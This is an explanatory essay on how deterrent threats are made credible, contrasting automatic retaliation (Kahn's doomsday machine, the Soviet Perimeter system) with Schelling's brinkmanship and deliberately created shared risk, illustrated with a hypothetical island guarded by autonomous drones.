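# Automatic retaliation and deliberately created risk: two ways to make a deterrent threat believable

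## Why a threat that would ruin both sides is hard to believe

Deterrence means persuading an adversary not to do something by threatening harm if it does. Police forces and trade ministries practise it, but the theory took its present shape in the Cold War, once the United States and the Soviet Union could each absorb a nuclear attack and still destroy the attacker. Strategists call that condition mutual assured destruction. Each government could threaten almost unlimited damage, but each also had good reason to doubt that the other would carry out its threat.

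Suppose a government announces that it will answer the invasion of an ally with nuclear war, and the adversary invades anyway. The government must now either accept the loss of its ally or start a war that would destroy its own cities. Carrying out the threat would be irrational, since it would add a catastrophe to a defeat. The adversary can foresee this before invading, and may decide that the threat is a bluff. A threat's credibility is how likely the adversary thinks it is that the threatened harm will follow defiance, and it can be low even when nobody doubts that the missiles work.

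A threat can deter even when the adversary doubts it will be carried out. An adversary who puts the chance of annihilation at two or three per cent may well hold back. But one who badly wants what it stands to gain, or who thinks the other side's leaders are too sensible to carry out the threat, may go ahead.

Slantchev (2014), in the university lecture notes *National Security Strategy*, traces the problem to a general feature of threats, which is that they burden the person who makes them only when they fail. (A promise burdens its maker when it succeeds.) Dixit, McAdams and Skeath (2023) infer that, although the threatened response would hurt both players, there is no apparent upper limit on how terrible it may be, because nobody has to carry out a threat that works. The possibility of error sets a limit, since the adversary may defy the threat or the threatened action may happen by accident.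 A strategist who takes either possibility seriously will want the smallest threat that works.

According to Slantchev, the Red Army was much stronger than any force NATO could muster against it in Western Europe, so an American pledge to defend the region was in effect a pledge to use nuclear weapons, and many Europeans and Americans doubted that the United States would go that far. Part of the American answer was to station troops there. They could not have won a land war, but a Soviet attack would have had to go through them, and Slantchev thinks it highly unlikely that the United States would have calmly accepted tens of thousands of its own dead. The troops served as a tripwire, an arrangement in which a visible act by the adversary sets off a response. The Soviets could also overcome them only by attacking in strength, which would have made Soviet intentions unmistakable.

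### The vocabulary of threats

Compellence means persuading an adversary to do something, or to stop doing something, by threat or by pressure already applied. It is more demanding than deterrence, and the practical difference is mostly timing. A government can draw a deterrent line and then wait for decades, but to compel it needs a deadline, because otherwise the adversary can stall without ever having to refuse. Slantchev's example is Adlai Stevenson, the US ambassador to the United Nations during the Cuban missile crisis of 1962, who told the Soviets that he was prepared to wait for an answer until hell froze over. Slantchev considers this exceedingly bad strategy, since the Soviets could have used the wait to make their missiles operational.

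Deterrent threats are vulnerable to what strategists call salami tactics, in which the adversary advances in steps too small to justify the threatened response. Slantchev imagines the Soviets taking West Berlin this way. They send military advisers to East Germany, then tank brigades to train the people being advised, then a division to calm border incidents that the Soviets themselves arranged. The Americans cannot point to an invasion at any stage. A threat of total war is especially vulnerable to this tactic because no single step is worth a total war.

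A threat's credibility also depends on whether the defender threatens punishment or denial. Deterrence by punishment threatens harm to something the adversary values, perhaps far from the dispute, but leaves the adversary physically able to take what it came for. Deterrence by denial threatens to make the attempt fail, for instance by sinking the invasion fleet. The credibility problem mainly affects punishment, because punishing the adversary after a successful invasion saves nothing and may provoke retaliation. A defender usually wants to carry out a denial threat anyway, since doing so saves the thing under attack. But denial can also be hard to believe when a local defence could drag both sides into a larger war, because the defender might refuse to take that risk.

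The usual way to make a doubtful threat believable is to commit to it, by taking a step that penalises backing down or makes it impossible. The American garrison added a penalty, because backing down would have meant abandoning dead soldiers. For a step that makes backing down impossible, Slantchev requires that the adversary can observe it and that the person who takes it cannot reverse it.

Slantchev uses a small game to show why giving up an option can help a player. Two players each choose whether to escalate a crisis. If both do, each loses 5. If only one does, that player gains 1 and the other loses 1, and if neither does, nothing changes. Without any commitment, each player would like to escalate against an opponent who yields and to yield to an opponent who escalates. Slantchev thinks it reasonable to predict that each escalates one time in five, the rate that leaves the opponent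 indifferent between escalating and yielding. The disaster of both escalating then happens 4 per cent of the time, and each player loses 0.2 on average.

Suppose one player first visibly destroys the option of backing down, as an army does when it burns the bridge behind it. The opponent must then choose between certain war, losing 5, and retreat, losing 1, and so retreats. The player who burned the bridge gains 1 instead of an expected loss of 0.2. This works only if the opponent can still retreat. If both players burn their bridges before either notices what the other has done, both lose 5.

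### Chess with a disaster rule

A step beyond bridge-burning is to make the response no longer depend on anyone's will. There are two different ways to do this, and the American economist Thomas Schelling compared them in *Arms and Influence* (1966) by changing the rules of chess.

Schelling begins by adding a fourth outcome, disaster, to the usual win, loss and draw in chess. In a disaster, both players pay a heavy fine that leaves each worse off than if they had lost. The game ends in disaster as soon as one player has a queen across the centre line while the other has a knight across it.

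Schelling argues that skilled players will never end a game this way. One of the two pieces has to cross first, and that crossing is harmless. The second crossing causes the disaster, and the player who makes it knows beforehand that it will. Since disaster is worse than defeat, no advantage on the board could justify the move. Yet the rule affects play a good deal. White can keep Black's queen at home as long as White has a knight across the line, and can keep both of Black's knights at home by sending its own queen over first. Players will therefore race to get the blocking piece across. The penalty prevents the second crossing as effectively as an ordinary rule of chess forbidding it would.

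In this game, White does not have to convince Black that White would choose ruin for both of them, because White has no such choice to make. The referee stops the game, and everyone knows it. The counterpart in international politics is automatic retaliation, in which a mechanism responds once a stated condition is met, with no further human decision. The best-known attempt to build something like this is the Soviet Perimeter system, which was designed to get a launch order out even if an attack had killed the country's leaders.

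Schelling then changes one rule so that the referee rolls a die when an opposing queen and knight are both across the centre line. If a one comes up, the game ends in disaster. Otherwise play continues, and the referee rolls again if both pieces are still across the line after the next move.

The second crossing now carries a one-in-six chance of disaster, which a player may well accept for a strong enough position. More importantly, a player can now cross in order to create the danger. Suppose White's knight is already over the line and Black sends the queen across. Both players now face a roll of the die at every move until one of them withdraws. If neither does, the cumulative chance of disaster is about 17 per cent after one roll, 31 per cent after two, 42 per cent after three and 52 per cent after four. Black is betting that White will find this risk harder to bear than Black does and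 will pull the knight back. White may be making the same bet about the queen.

Under the fixed rule, a player could not go a little way into danger and wait to see who gave way, because there was nothing between perfect safety and certain ruin. The die creates risks in between, so a sane player can make a threat and carry it out. "I will destroy us both" is hard to believe from anyone who has a choice, but "I will leave my queen where it is for one more move" is believable, and it frightens the opponent because it too could ruin both players. Schelling calls this a fractional threat, one that the threatener will carry out with a probability below one. The danger is manufactured risk, a chance of shared disaster that the threatener creates on purpose and cannot fully control. Brinkmanship is the use of such risk to make the other side give way first.

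The drawback of the die is that two good players can each make a defensible decision at every turn, never choose disaster, and still have to pay the fine. Under the fixed rule, a game between competent players would end in disaster only if one of them blundered.

Real crises have no referee like Schelling's, who never misreads the board. Nor do the two sides know the exact odds, as his players do. Schelling elsewhere imagined a box containing a roulette wheel that could set off a general war at any spin. Governments do not own such boxes, so a theory of brinkmanship has to explain where the risk comes from instead. In *The Psychology of Nuclear Brinkmanship*, Pauly and McDermott (2023) include leaders' self-control among the sources, alongside accidents.

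### The island

An imaginary case helps in comparing the two remedies. State A holds an island that state B wants, and guards it with armed autonomous drones set to attack landing craft that enter a declared zone around the shore. B is considering a landing. Each state could ruin the other in a wider war, and neither would choose such a war for the sake of the island.

People use the word "autonomous" for everything from guided missiles to science-fiction robots. The Congressional Research Service (2026) notes that there is no agreed international definition of a lethal autonomous weapon system. American definitions depend mainly on what the human operator does, regardless of how sophisticated the machine is. This report follows the Department of Defense's *DoDD 3000.09 ("Autonomy in weapon systems")* (2023), which defines an autonomous weapon as one that, once switched on, can "select and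 engage targets without further intervention by an operator."

That wording may change. In the White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026), issued on 5 June 2026, President Trump ordered the Secretary of War to update the directive within 90 days, by early September, and to review it every year. The update was still pending on 24 July, when Just Security published *The Pentagon's Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don't Need an Overhaul*, which argues for tightening the existing terms. Anyone who needs the exact legal wording will need to check for a later text. In *Defining Autonomy*, published by the Washington think tank CSIS, Kateryna Bondar and Matt Mande argue for a broader change. They want the definition to also cover the software that picks targets and directs the drones, because the decision to strike is increasingly made there.

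A's drones are autonomous under the 2023 definition. The Pentagon calls a weapon semi-autonomous if it engages only individual targets or specific groups of targets that an operator has selected, such as one particular flotilla. "Landing craft inside the zone" is a general class of targets, not a specific group, so the drones select the targets.

The drones would still be autonomous if an officer on the island could call them off. The Pentagon treats such "operator-supervised" weapons as a subset of autonomous ones, and its policy requires only that designs allow "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force", which doesn't necessarily mean that a person approves each shot. So a weapon can be autonomous without making retaliation automatic. If a human can stop the drones in time, B again has to judge whether A has the resolve to let them retaliate.

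The drones also do not commit A's government to the ruinous wider war that it would like B to fear. Sinking landing craft is denial, which A would probably want to do anyway. A wider war might follow, but if B gets ashore despite the drones, A's government still has to choose whether to fight it, just like the government whose ally has just fallen.

A could try to close that gap with something like Schelling's fixed rule, making a much larger response to the landing automatic. Or it could rely on something closer to the die, and keep armed machines and warships so near B's forces that a clash at the beach might spread even if neither government wanted it to. But B need not begin with a landing. It can send a survey ship, then a fishing fleet, then a coastguard cutter to protect the fishermen, and A would have to decide which of those ships its drones should treat as landing craft.

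## Judging a threat of certain, automatic retaliation

Suppose State A buries sensors along the island's beaches and connects them to missiles aimed at B's ports and cities. If B's troops come ashore, the missiles launch automatically, and nobody in A's government can stop them. A explains this to B, and B believes it.

A's leaders no longer have to decide whether a lost island is worth a ruinous war. B knows this, so it cannot plan to land first and bargain afterwards. B alone now determines whether there will be a war by choosing whether to land.

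Schelling, in *The Art of Commitment*, a chapter of *Arms and Influence*, calls what A has handed over the "last clear chance", a term from accident law. Before a collision there is often a moment when only one driver can still turn aside, and the doctrine holds that driver responsible. When two governments both dread a collision, Schelling argues, the advantage often goes to the one that arranges matters in its own favour and leaves the last clear chance to the other. Protesters who lie down in front of a bulldozer use the same principle, because once the driver can stop faster than they can get out of the way, only the driver can prevent bloodshed.

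The protesters rely on a driver who can see them, has working brakes and does not want to kill anyone. Schelling attaches similar conditions to the nuclear case. The Soviet leaders would have to understand exactly what would happen if they broke the rules, and be in control of themselves. He thinks that if the United States could be sure of both, it would not be crazy to commit itself to a ruinous response, because the response would never happen.

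Schelling doubted that an American government could make anyone believe it had made its retaliation automatic. The Soviets would expect Washington to think again and find a way to give them what Schelling's children called "one more chance". A government can also say its response is automatic when it isn't. In 1959 the Soviet premier, Nikita Khrushchev, warned the American diplomat Averell Harriman against sending tanks into Berlin. "Our rockets will fly automatically," he said, and his colleagues around the table repeated the last word in chorus. Schelling notes that Khrushchev may not have had any missiles able to reach Washington at the time.

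During the Cuban missile crisis, President Kennedy similarly declared that the United States would answer any nuclear missile fired from Cuba at any country in the western hemisphere with "a full retaliatory response upon the Soviet Union." This conflicted with his policy of proportioning the response to the provocation, but Schelling thinks the announcement must still have made all-out war after a single explosion somewhat more likely. However, both Khrushchev and Kennedy left people to decide whether to retaliate. Anyone judging a threat of this kind should find out what physically happens between the crossing of the line and the response, and who could interrupt it.

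### A world of infallible tripwires

Later in the same book Schelling imagines a world in which adversaries believe every threat completely or not at all. Governments hurry to surround whatever they hold or claim with infallible tripwires, troop barriers and automatic alarms, much as settlers once raced to stake out land in the American West. Once they finish, the borders stay fixed, and nobody ever suffers the penalty because nobody in their right mind crosses a line.

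Such a world would be safe only under some demanding conditions, and each of them is easy to break at the island.

**Both sides can identify the line.** "B's soldiers standing on the beach" is a fairly clear line. B could cross an unclear one, such as "aggression against the island", while sincerely believing it had not.

**Detection is reliable.** The mechanism needs a high hit rate (it responds when B lands) and a very low false-alarm rate (it responds when B hasn't landed). False alarms matter more than misses. If the sensors would catch nine landings out of ten, B still faces a 90 per cent chance of ruin and will probably stay at home. A false alarm destroys both countries even though B has done nothing.

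**Nobody crosses by accident.** Threats work on decisions. They cannot deter a ferry whose engine has failed, or a colonel who lands without orders.

**The two sides' threats must be compatible.** Suppose A's missiles will fire if B's supply ships enter the strait, and B's will fire if those ships have not passed through by Friday. Either threat might have worked alone, but together they guarantee a war, because one side's missiles will fire whether or not the ships enter.

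**The adversary can live with the demand.** B must prefer living without the island to being ruined for as long as the mechanism is running. Automatic retaliation suits deterrence better than compellence partly because a compellent threat needs a deadline. A storm or a cabinet crisis could make B miss the deadline and set off the missiles even though B was trying to comply.

Real arrangements meet these conditions only in part. Schelling writes in the 1980 edition of *The Strategy of Conflict* that whether a tripwire works, and whether the Russians expect it to work, are both matters of probability. So even when A threatens certain retaliation, B has to judge how likely it is, guessing whether the missiles are really connected, whether the sensors work and whether A has kept a secret off switch.

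### Kahn's doomsday machine

Herman Kahn, a nuclear strategist at the RAND Corporation, took automatic retaliation to its extreme in his book *On Thermonuclear War* (1960). He supposed that ten billion dollars would buy a machine able to destroy the earth. Its owners bury it thousands of feet underground and connect it to a computer that reads thousands of sensors across the United States. If, say, five nuclear bombs explode over the country, the computer sets off the machine. Kahn also described the device that autumn in his article *The Arms Race and Some of Its Hazards* (1960).

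Kahn listed six qualities that a deterrent should have and rated the machine on each. He did this to test how strategists talked about deterrence, not to recommend the machine.

| A deterrent should be | Does the machine qualify? | Kahn's reason |
|---|---|---|
| Frightening | Yes | Nobody could devise anything worse |
| Inexorable | Yes | An attacker could hardly destroy it before it went off, and no official could lose heart or give in to threats |
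| Persuasive | Yes | Even the most simple-minded could understand what it does |
| Cheap | Most likely | It would cost little compared with existing forces |
| Not prone to accident | Better than its rivals, but not well enough | It is simple and has few buttons, yet the chance of an accidental or unauthorised firing would still be too high to accept |
| Controllable | No | Once the condition is met, nobody can intervene |

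Kahn thought the machine would probably beat any existing or proposed weapon on the first five qualities, but he rejected it because of the sixth, controllability. If deterrence fails, the machine "will kill too many people, and kill them too automatically." Giving the country's leaders a reliable switch would not solve the problem, because he did not believe the United States or NATO would spend billions to give a few people the power of life and death over the whole world. A switch would also bring back the original doubt about whether anyone would use it. The machine is inexorable because nobody can control it, so better engineering cannot make it both fully inexorable and fully controllable.

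Kahn also thought the United States and NATO would reluctantly contemplate one or two hundred million deaths if deterrence failed, but would not buy a system that put one or two billion lives at stake, even if it made failure less likely. Most decision-makers, he wrote, would rather come close to surrendering, or run a large risk of surprise attack, than own the machine. In two years of briefings, he found that senior officers and officials almost universally disliked it. The exceptions were mostly scientists and engineers, who in his view had concentrated on making deterrence as effective as possible and forgotten everything else.

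Some of his ratings seem generous. He calls the machine persuasive because its effects are easy to understand, but an adversary also has to believe that it exists and is switched on. Its good rating on accidents depends heavily on its trigger, because five nuclear explosions over American territory are hard to confuse with anything else.

Kahn's second version, which he named the Doomsday-in-a-Hurry Machine, had a less obvious trigger. The United States would feed its computer news of world affairs and publish a "Soviet Criminal Code" listing everything the Soviets must not do. If the computer detected a violation, it would blow up the world. The Soviets would rush to build their own machine and publish their own code, and the first paragraph of each code would probably forbid the other side to have a machine. Even if the Americans published first and the Soviets held back, nobody could define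 all the lesser provocations unambiguously, so the first difference of interpretation would end the world.

State A's mechanism is more like this second machine than the first. A landing on a disputed island is a much smaller offence than a nuclear attack, and it can take many more forms.

Allies have reason to dislike such a threat too. In an extract collected in *Herman Kahn* (Wohlstetter, 2010), Kahn warns about using the threat of general war to prevent minor provocations, which are almost bound to happen anyway. He argues that the threat is too dangerous for allies to live with if it is believable, and that they will consider the defence unreliable if it isn't.

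Kahn did not expect either superpower to build a doomsday machine, because both had a good deal to lose. He worried more about some later state that was rich enough to build one and desperate or ambitious enough to gamble everything. He thought such a state would probably use the machine to protect itself from attack while it bullied its neighbours by other means, rather than threaten to end the world. The automatic threat would then be purely defensive in its stated terms, but it would still help its owner coerce others.

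### Perimeter, the nearest real case

Daniel Ellsberg, who had worked with Kahn at RAND, recalled that in 1961 Kahn was sure neither superpower had built such a system or ever would. By the mid-1980s the Soviet Union had tested Perimeter, often called the Dead Hand, which resembled Kahn's machine in some ways.

The Soviets built it to cope with decapitation, an attack that kills a country's leaders or cuts them off from their weapons. Bruce Blair (2014) writes that both superpowers were extremely vulnerable to this during the Cold War and that both closely guarded the secret. Secret American studies concluded that a small number of Soviet weapons could kill the United States' political and military leaders and destroy its means of sending launch orders. After a similar attack, the Soviet Union might have had plenty of missiles left but nobody able to launch them.

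Podvig (2025), in *Soviet and Russian false alarms and nuclear weapons incidents*, explains that in normal peacetime Soviet weapons physically could not carry out a launch order. In a crisis, the leaders could send a preliminary command, short of a launch order, that connected the channels through which a launch order could travel and gave a reserve command post conditional authority to send one.

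Next, according to *Out of the Loop* (Schwartz and Horowitz, 2025), a network of sensors monitored radiation, ground tremors and air pressure for signs of a nuclear explosion on Soviet soil. If it found them, the system checked whether the communications link to the leadership still worked. If it did, the leaders could decide for themselves. If not, the system treated them as dead and transferred launch authority to a lower-level officer in a protected bunker. Special command missiles could then transmit the launch order directly to the silos, bypassing every headquarters in between.

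The Soviets tested this last stage on 13 November 1984. According to *The Dead Hand* (Smith, 2009), a missile took off from Kapustin Yar in southern Russia, and about forty minutes later an intercontinental missile left its silo in Kazakhstan. Western satellites recorded the launch, but analysts saw nothing unusual in it and didn't understand what it meant until after the Berlin Wall fell.

People still disagree about how automatic Perimeter was. The War Zone's *No, The United States Doesn't Have An Automatic "Dead Hand" Trigger* quotes a 1993 *New York Times* story in which the system, once switched on, sends the launch signals by itself. Podvig's account, which draws on Soviet documents, is more cautious. Nobody outside knows how much freedom the officers in the reserve post had. The documents suggest that in the 1980s officials discussed a fully automatic mode, which they would have switched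 on, and told the adversary about, during a period of threat. The idea did not win enough support among the leadership, and the system never operated that way. On this evidence, someone in the chain of command would still have had to assess the situation before sending the order.

Perimeter was therefore a system of delegation. Its machinery detected the explosions, tested the link and transferred the authority to launch to an officer, who might have refused to use it. An American planner could hardly have counted on a refusal, since the officer would have been in a bunker with strong evidence that nuclear weapons had hit the country and that the government was gone. But the possibility of refusal separates Perimeter from Kahn's machine, and it was also a safeguard against faulty sensors.

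Perimeter is weak evidence that automatic retaliation can coerce anyone. The Soviets built it in case they were unable to retaliate, whereas State A's government might be unwilling to. Few people doubt that a country will want to strike back after a nuclear attack on its capital, so the Soviets did not need a machine to prove their resolve. The conditions for using it were also unusually clear, because nuclear explosions at home together with the loss of the leadership are much easier to identify than a provocation abroad.

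The Soviets also kept quiet about it. Podvig notes that they made no attempt to explain the basic principles of their nuclear command procedures to the United States. A mechanism cannot deter an adversary that has never heard of it, as in Stanley Kubrick's satirical film *Dr. Strangelove* (1964), where the Soviets switch on their doomsday machine a few days before they planned to announce it. The Soviet leadership turned down the fully automatic mode, which would have included notice to the adversary and come much closer to the threat that Schelling and Kahn discussed.

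Perimeter shows that a government can build most of the machinery for automatic retaliation, and that arranging retaliation in advance may make it less hasty. Soviet leaders who expected some of their missiles and a launch order to survive an attack could wait for proof that one had happened. A threat to fire automatically if another country defends its ally would serve a different purpose, coercion. In *Putting Armageddon on Autopilot*, Schwartz and Horowitz (2026) call Perimeter fundamentally defensive and treat coercive use as a separate question. Because there is so little historical evidence on it, they ran survey experiments with British legislators and members of the public.

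### How the threat goes wrong, and how to tell

An automatic threat works only if the adversary would rather obey than be ruined and is able to obey. The side making the threat can misjudge both. Kahn pointed out that a sane government might decide that going to war was less risky than letting the current crisis continue. An observer should look for signs that obeying is becoming harder. For example, the adversary's leaders may be telling their public that the situation is intolerable, or may expect to lose power if they back down. Units acting without orders are another bad sign, because the threat can only restrain people who wait for permission to act. If the adversary keeps preparing to cross the line after being told exactly what will happen, it either doesn't believe the threat or no longer cares.

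Sensors can also be wrong. A RAND study of accidental nuclear war lists a false indication by the Dead Hand as one of three main paths to it. The best-known Soviet false alarm came from a different system. On the night of 26 September 1983, early-warning satellites reported several missiles approaching from the United States. The duty officer, Stanislav Petrov, checked for visual confirmation and correctly reported a false alarm. Podvig explains that Soviet procedure gave further protection against such mistakes. The leaders would normally have waited for nuclear explosions on their territory before ordering a launch, and might have treated even a single explosion as an accident.

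A mechanism that acts on a warning alone has no such protection. The danger is easiest to spot in the design, when the trigger relies on one type of sensor, or on a signal that something harmless can also produce, and there is no time for checking. Schwartz and Horowitz add that opaque machine-learning software may be riskier here than fixed rules like Perimeter's, because people may not understand how it reaches its decisions. During an alarm, the sign of a false warning is that nothing else the adversary is doing fits an attack.

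The risk from even rare errors accumulates over time. Kahn considered a 1-in-100 chance of accidental war each year unsatisfactory because it could not be allowed to continue indefinitely. At that rate, the chance of at least one accidental war over thirty years is about 26 per cent.

Sometimes the sensors work perfectly but the line that triggers retaliation is in the wrong place. If A's forbidden zone includes B's fishing grounds, crews will stray into it by mistake within a season. Signs that the line is too close to B's ordinary activity include near misses, arguments about whether an incident counted, and repeated exceptions. If A can still make exceptions, it has not really given up the choice of whether to retaliate, and B will notice. A could remove its ability to make exceptions, but then a fishing crew's navigation error could destroy both countries.

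The owner may also be unwilling to switch the mechanism on. Schwartz and Horowitz observe that political leaders dislike giving up control over important decisions. A government that thinks automation will frighten its adversary therefore has good reason to say the mechanism is on while leaving it off to avoid the risk. Outsiders would struggle to check the claim, because states are unlikely to share source code that would reveal their weaknesses to an enemy. The claim is easier to believe from a government that is losing a war, or from an autocrat known to distrust the army, and spies or intercepted messages may help show whether it is true.

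A's behaviour is probably a better guide than its announcements to whether its retaliation is automatic. A government that had really connected sensors on its beaches to its missiles would have strong reasons to publish the exact position of the line, warn passing ships and keep its own crews away from the sensors. If A keeps holding landing exercises on the same beaches, the mechanism is probably switched off, or somebody in A's capital can still stop it.

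## Judging a threat that works through shared risk

If somebody in A's capital can still stop the missiles, A is telling B only that it may retaliate. Schelling begins "The Threat That Leaves Something to Chance", chapter 8 of *The Strategy of Conflict*, by explaining why this is usually a poor threat. By saying it may retaliate, A admits that it may not and that it has kept the choice, so B can again doubt that A would choose ruin. If B goes ahead and A does nothing, A can at least deny having bluffed, but B has now seen what A does when free to choose.

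Schelling thinks a threat of this kind can still work if "the final decision is not altogether under the threatener's control." The message is then closer to "I may or may not, and even I can't be sure which." The uncertainty has to come from something other than the threatener's preferences, such as an accident, an ally, a flaw in how a government makes decisions, or a process that nobody fully understands.

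His main example is a war that starts inadvertently. Suppose the Soviets notice that whenever they act aggressively, tension rises and American forces go on alert. Crews on alert can act quickly, and both sides are more likely to misread an ambiguous signal. The chance of war therefore rises when the Soviets act aggressively and falls when they stop, even if no American president would choose war over the issue. Washington doesn't have to intend this as a threat, since it may only be taking sensible precautions.

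In Schelling's view, even an orderly government with level-headed leaders can't remove this uncertainty. Its decision in a crisis may depend on who is in the room, which staff studies are finished and how forcefully one adviser argues. Leaders may also delegate part of the decision to someone who would choose differently.

### The brink as a slope

Schelling describes the brink of war as a curved slope that gets steeper towards a chasm, with two climbers roped together on it. The footing is uneven, and neither the climbers nor anyone watching can say exactly how likely a slip is, or how much one more step adds to the risk. A climber can fall while trying hard not to, and will drag the other down. Schelling objects to the way people often picture the brink, as the edge of a cliff, because someone can stand firmly there and decide whether to jump. Two roped climbers would have little to fear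 from each other at such an edge, since neither wants to jump.

Brinkmanship therefore requires more than a dramatic gesture. If A's president flies to the island and declares that the country stands on the brink of war, but A's captains have strict orders to stay five miles from B's ships, an accidental clash is unlikely. The risk is greater if A says nothing but orders its patrol boats to cut across the bows of B's survey ships at night. Two boats might collide, a gunner might open fire, or a rescue might turn into a battle. B can reduce the danger by calling its ships home.

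A can also reduce the risk by calling off the patrol boats, and B may decide to wait for that. Schelling therefore prefers moves that the threatener cannot reverse, so that only the adversary's withdrawal can reduce the risk. Otherwise the threatener has started a contest of nerves that either side might win. He adds that even this may be better for a side that would have lost by default if nobody had acted.

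### Limited war as a source of risk

In the usual account of a limited war, each side makes a series of deliberate decisions. Western troops resist a small Soviet attack, the Soviets give up or send more troops, and eventually one side has to choose whether to start a general war. Schelling thought this account overlooked that fighting between great powers almost certainly makes general war more likely, even when both sides are trying to prevent it. A threat of limited war is therefore also a threat to expose both sides to the risk of a larger one, and it can deter even if the defender expects to lose the local fighting.

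Threatening a risk of war is also safer than threatening certain war if the defender has misjudged the adversary, who may be too committed to stop or unable to control its own allies. A defender who threatened certain war must then start one or lose credibility, while one who threatened a one-in-twenty chance of general war can carry out the threat in full and still have a 19-in-20 chance of avoiding that war. Schelling concedes that the threat may be weaker because it is also safer for the adversary.

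He revised the idea of the tripwire to match, describing Western troops in Europe as a series of wires, each attached to a chance mechanism. The daily probability of an explosion rose as an attacker crossed one after another. This offers a partial answer to salami tactics. B's survey ship, fishing fleet and coastguard cutter are each too minor to justify a war, but each can slightly raise the chance of one. If the step is small enough, however, B may accept the added risk.

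Schelling suggests that the side losing a limited war may want to keep the chance of general war moderate but above zero. It could do this, for instance, by bringing in new weapons, widening the area of fighting or taking on headstrong allies, but not by simply announcing a higher probability. President Kennedy reasoned similarly during the Berlin crisis of 1961. In a letter that Pauly and McDermott quote, he told NATO's commander, Lauris Norstad, that the Soviets would not find the nuclear deterrent credible unless they saw that NATO was ready to fight at a lower level, with the risk of escalation that this involved. He also acknowledged that the allies would only partly control the timing and scale of any nuclear use.

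Schram (2025), in *Conflicts that Leave Something to Chance*, presents a mathematical model in which this danger depends on how long the conventional fighting lasts. On each extra day, a warning system may fail, a soldier may misread a map, or an air raid may damage the enemy's nuclear command network. Evenly matched armies fight for longer. In the model, if the nuclear risk is small to begin with, a war that one side is 90 per cent likely to win ends nearly three times as fast as an even contest and carries a little over a third of the nuclear risk.

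Two of Schram's results should worry a government that relies on shared risk. First, the risk can make the defender less willing to fight, and the defender then needs more conventional forces to deter an attack than it would without nuclear weapons. Second, an adversary who fears a long war has a reason to make it short. Schram suggests this may help explain why the Soviet Union crushed the Hungarian uprising of 1956 so decisively. B might likewise respond to A's risky patrols by seizing the whole island in one night.

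*Threading the Needle* (2025) describes a related power-risk trade-off: actions that put pressure on an adversary also raise the risk of escalation. It argues that a state can manage this trade-off if it has a conventional operation that would succeed without crossing the escalation thresholds it wants to respect. Such a state has less need to frighten its adversary with the risk of losing control.

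### Why compellence needs a risk that starts at once

An army that wants to deter an advance can burn the bridge behind it and stay where it is. To make the enemy retreat, it has to commit itself to moving forward, which Schelling compares to setting fire to the grass behind one's own army while the wind blows towards the enemy. Often the only way to commit to an action is to begin it, so a compellent threat, meaning one intended to make an adversary act, tends to be a punishment that continues until the adversary complies.

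The side making a threat can create a risk of ruin today and end it when the adversary gives in. It can't do this with certain ruin, because once that has begun there is nothing left to bargain over. Schelling imagines two people in a rowing boat, one of whom wants the other to row. A threat to tip the boat over and drown them both isn't believable, but rocking the boat is more persuasive, provided it really might tip over.

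He compares a 1 per cent weekly risk of an enormous disaster to steady weekly damage equal to 1 per cent of that disaster. He admits that the comparison is loose. The tactic makes sense only if the adversary can comply soon enough to keep the total risk tolerable.

### The box with the roulette wheel

Schelling's ideal device for compellence is a little black box with a roulette wheel inside. Its owner starts it and tells the Soviets that the wheel will spin once a day, with a stated chance each day of setting off total war. The owner also demonstrates that the box will keep running until the Soviets meet the demands, and that the owner cannot stop it. The owner never has to decide on war, so the Soviets gain nothing by doubting the owner's resolve.

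The daily odds of the box going off have to be low. An ordinary deterrent threat may be larger than necessary, but the excess does no harm as long as the adversary obeys. But the box starts spinning before the adversary has had time to obey. If it were certain to go off on the first day, it would destroy both countries before the Soviets could answer. Schelling therefore calls the small risk "a superior and necessary alternative" to the large, certain threat.

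He remarks in a footnote that the tactic may be less risky the more automatic the box is. If the owner can switch it off, the adversary has a reason to hold out in the hope that the owner will do so, and the risk accumulates while they wait. Suppose the daily risk is 1 per cent. An adversary who believes there is no switch and gives in after three days has exposed both countries to a total risk of about 3 per cent, while one who suspects there is a switch and holds out for sixty days has exposed them to about 45 per cent.

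Schelling was right to say only that the tactic "may" be less risky, because the box, like any automatic threat, depends on the adversary being able to obey. Suppose B's government orders its ships home and their captains refuse. A could see that B was trying, but without a switch it couldn't stop the wheel, and both countries would face the risk until B regained control of its navy.

The adversary also has to trust that complying will stop the box, and that the owner won't restart it with a new demand. Pauly and McDermott stress this need for reassurance, because a government that expects to suffer whatever it does has no reason to give in.

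Schelling also imagined a cruder version that a government might actually build. A European country with a small nuclear force wants Soviet troops out of Hungary. Every day it sends a missile over the Soviet Union carrying a nuclear weapon and a random device, which explodes the weapon somewhere over Soviet territory unless the Soviets shoot the missile down first. The European country never threatens to start a total war, but nobody can be sure of preventing one when weapons explode now and then and the Soviets respond however they feel they must.

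He meant this as an analogy for milder actions, such as sending an armoured column to Berlin if the Soviets closed the roads. He also believed that the American deployment of troops to Lebanon in 1958 succeeded precisely because it was risky. He offered this as an opinion and gave no evidence of what Soviet leaders feared at the time.

### What a quiet crisis proves

If A threatens certain retaliation and B defies the threat without setting anything off, B has good reason to think the threat was empty. Schelling argues that a threat of shared risk remains much more believable after being defied. If the Soviets create a crisis and no war follows, they have "little reason to suppose that their original estimate was wrong", just as surviving one round of Russian roulette doesn't show the game is safe.

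Suppose B thinks there is a 50 per cent chance that A's missiles are connected to the sensors on the beach, and that connected sensors would catch nine landings out of ten. After one landing with no response, B should lower the 50 per cent to about 9 per cent, and after a second, to about 1 per cent.

Now suppose B thinks there is a 50 per cent chance that A's aggressive patrols create a 5 per cent risk of war in each crisis, and a 50 per cent chance that they create none. After one quiet crisis, B should still put the chance that the risk is real at 49 per cent. After ten, it should be about 37 per cent.

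A threat of shared risk is therefore hard to discredit, even when the claimed risk is false. A government whose patrols are perfectly safe can go through several crises looking just like one whose patrols could start a war. If nothing ever happens, confidence in the danger declines only slowly.

An observer can learn more by looking for near misses. During the Cuban missile crisis, as Pauly and McDermott recount, an American U-2 spy plane strayed into Soviet airspace, Soviet forces shot down another over Cuba without Moscow's permission, and American warning systems produced several false alarms. The American fighters that responded to the first incident carried nuclear-tipped missiles because standard alert procedure called for them. The crisis ended peacefully, but these incidents are good evidence that it was dangerous. If A and B have confronted each other for months without a collision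 or a warning shot, the patrols are probably safer than A would like B to think.

### Where the chance comes from

The Cuban incidents also point to a difficulty in Schelling's account. After each incident, Kennedy and Khrushchev could still decide what to do next, and neither chose war. If leaders always keep that choice, and starting a nuclear war is always irrational, it's hard to see how rational leaders could end up in one.

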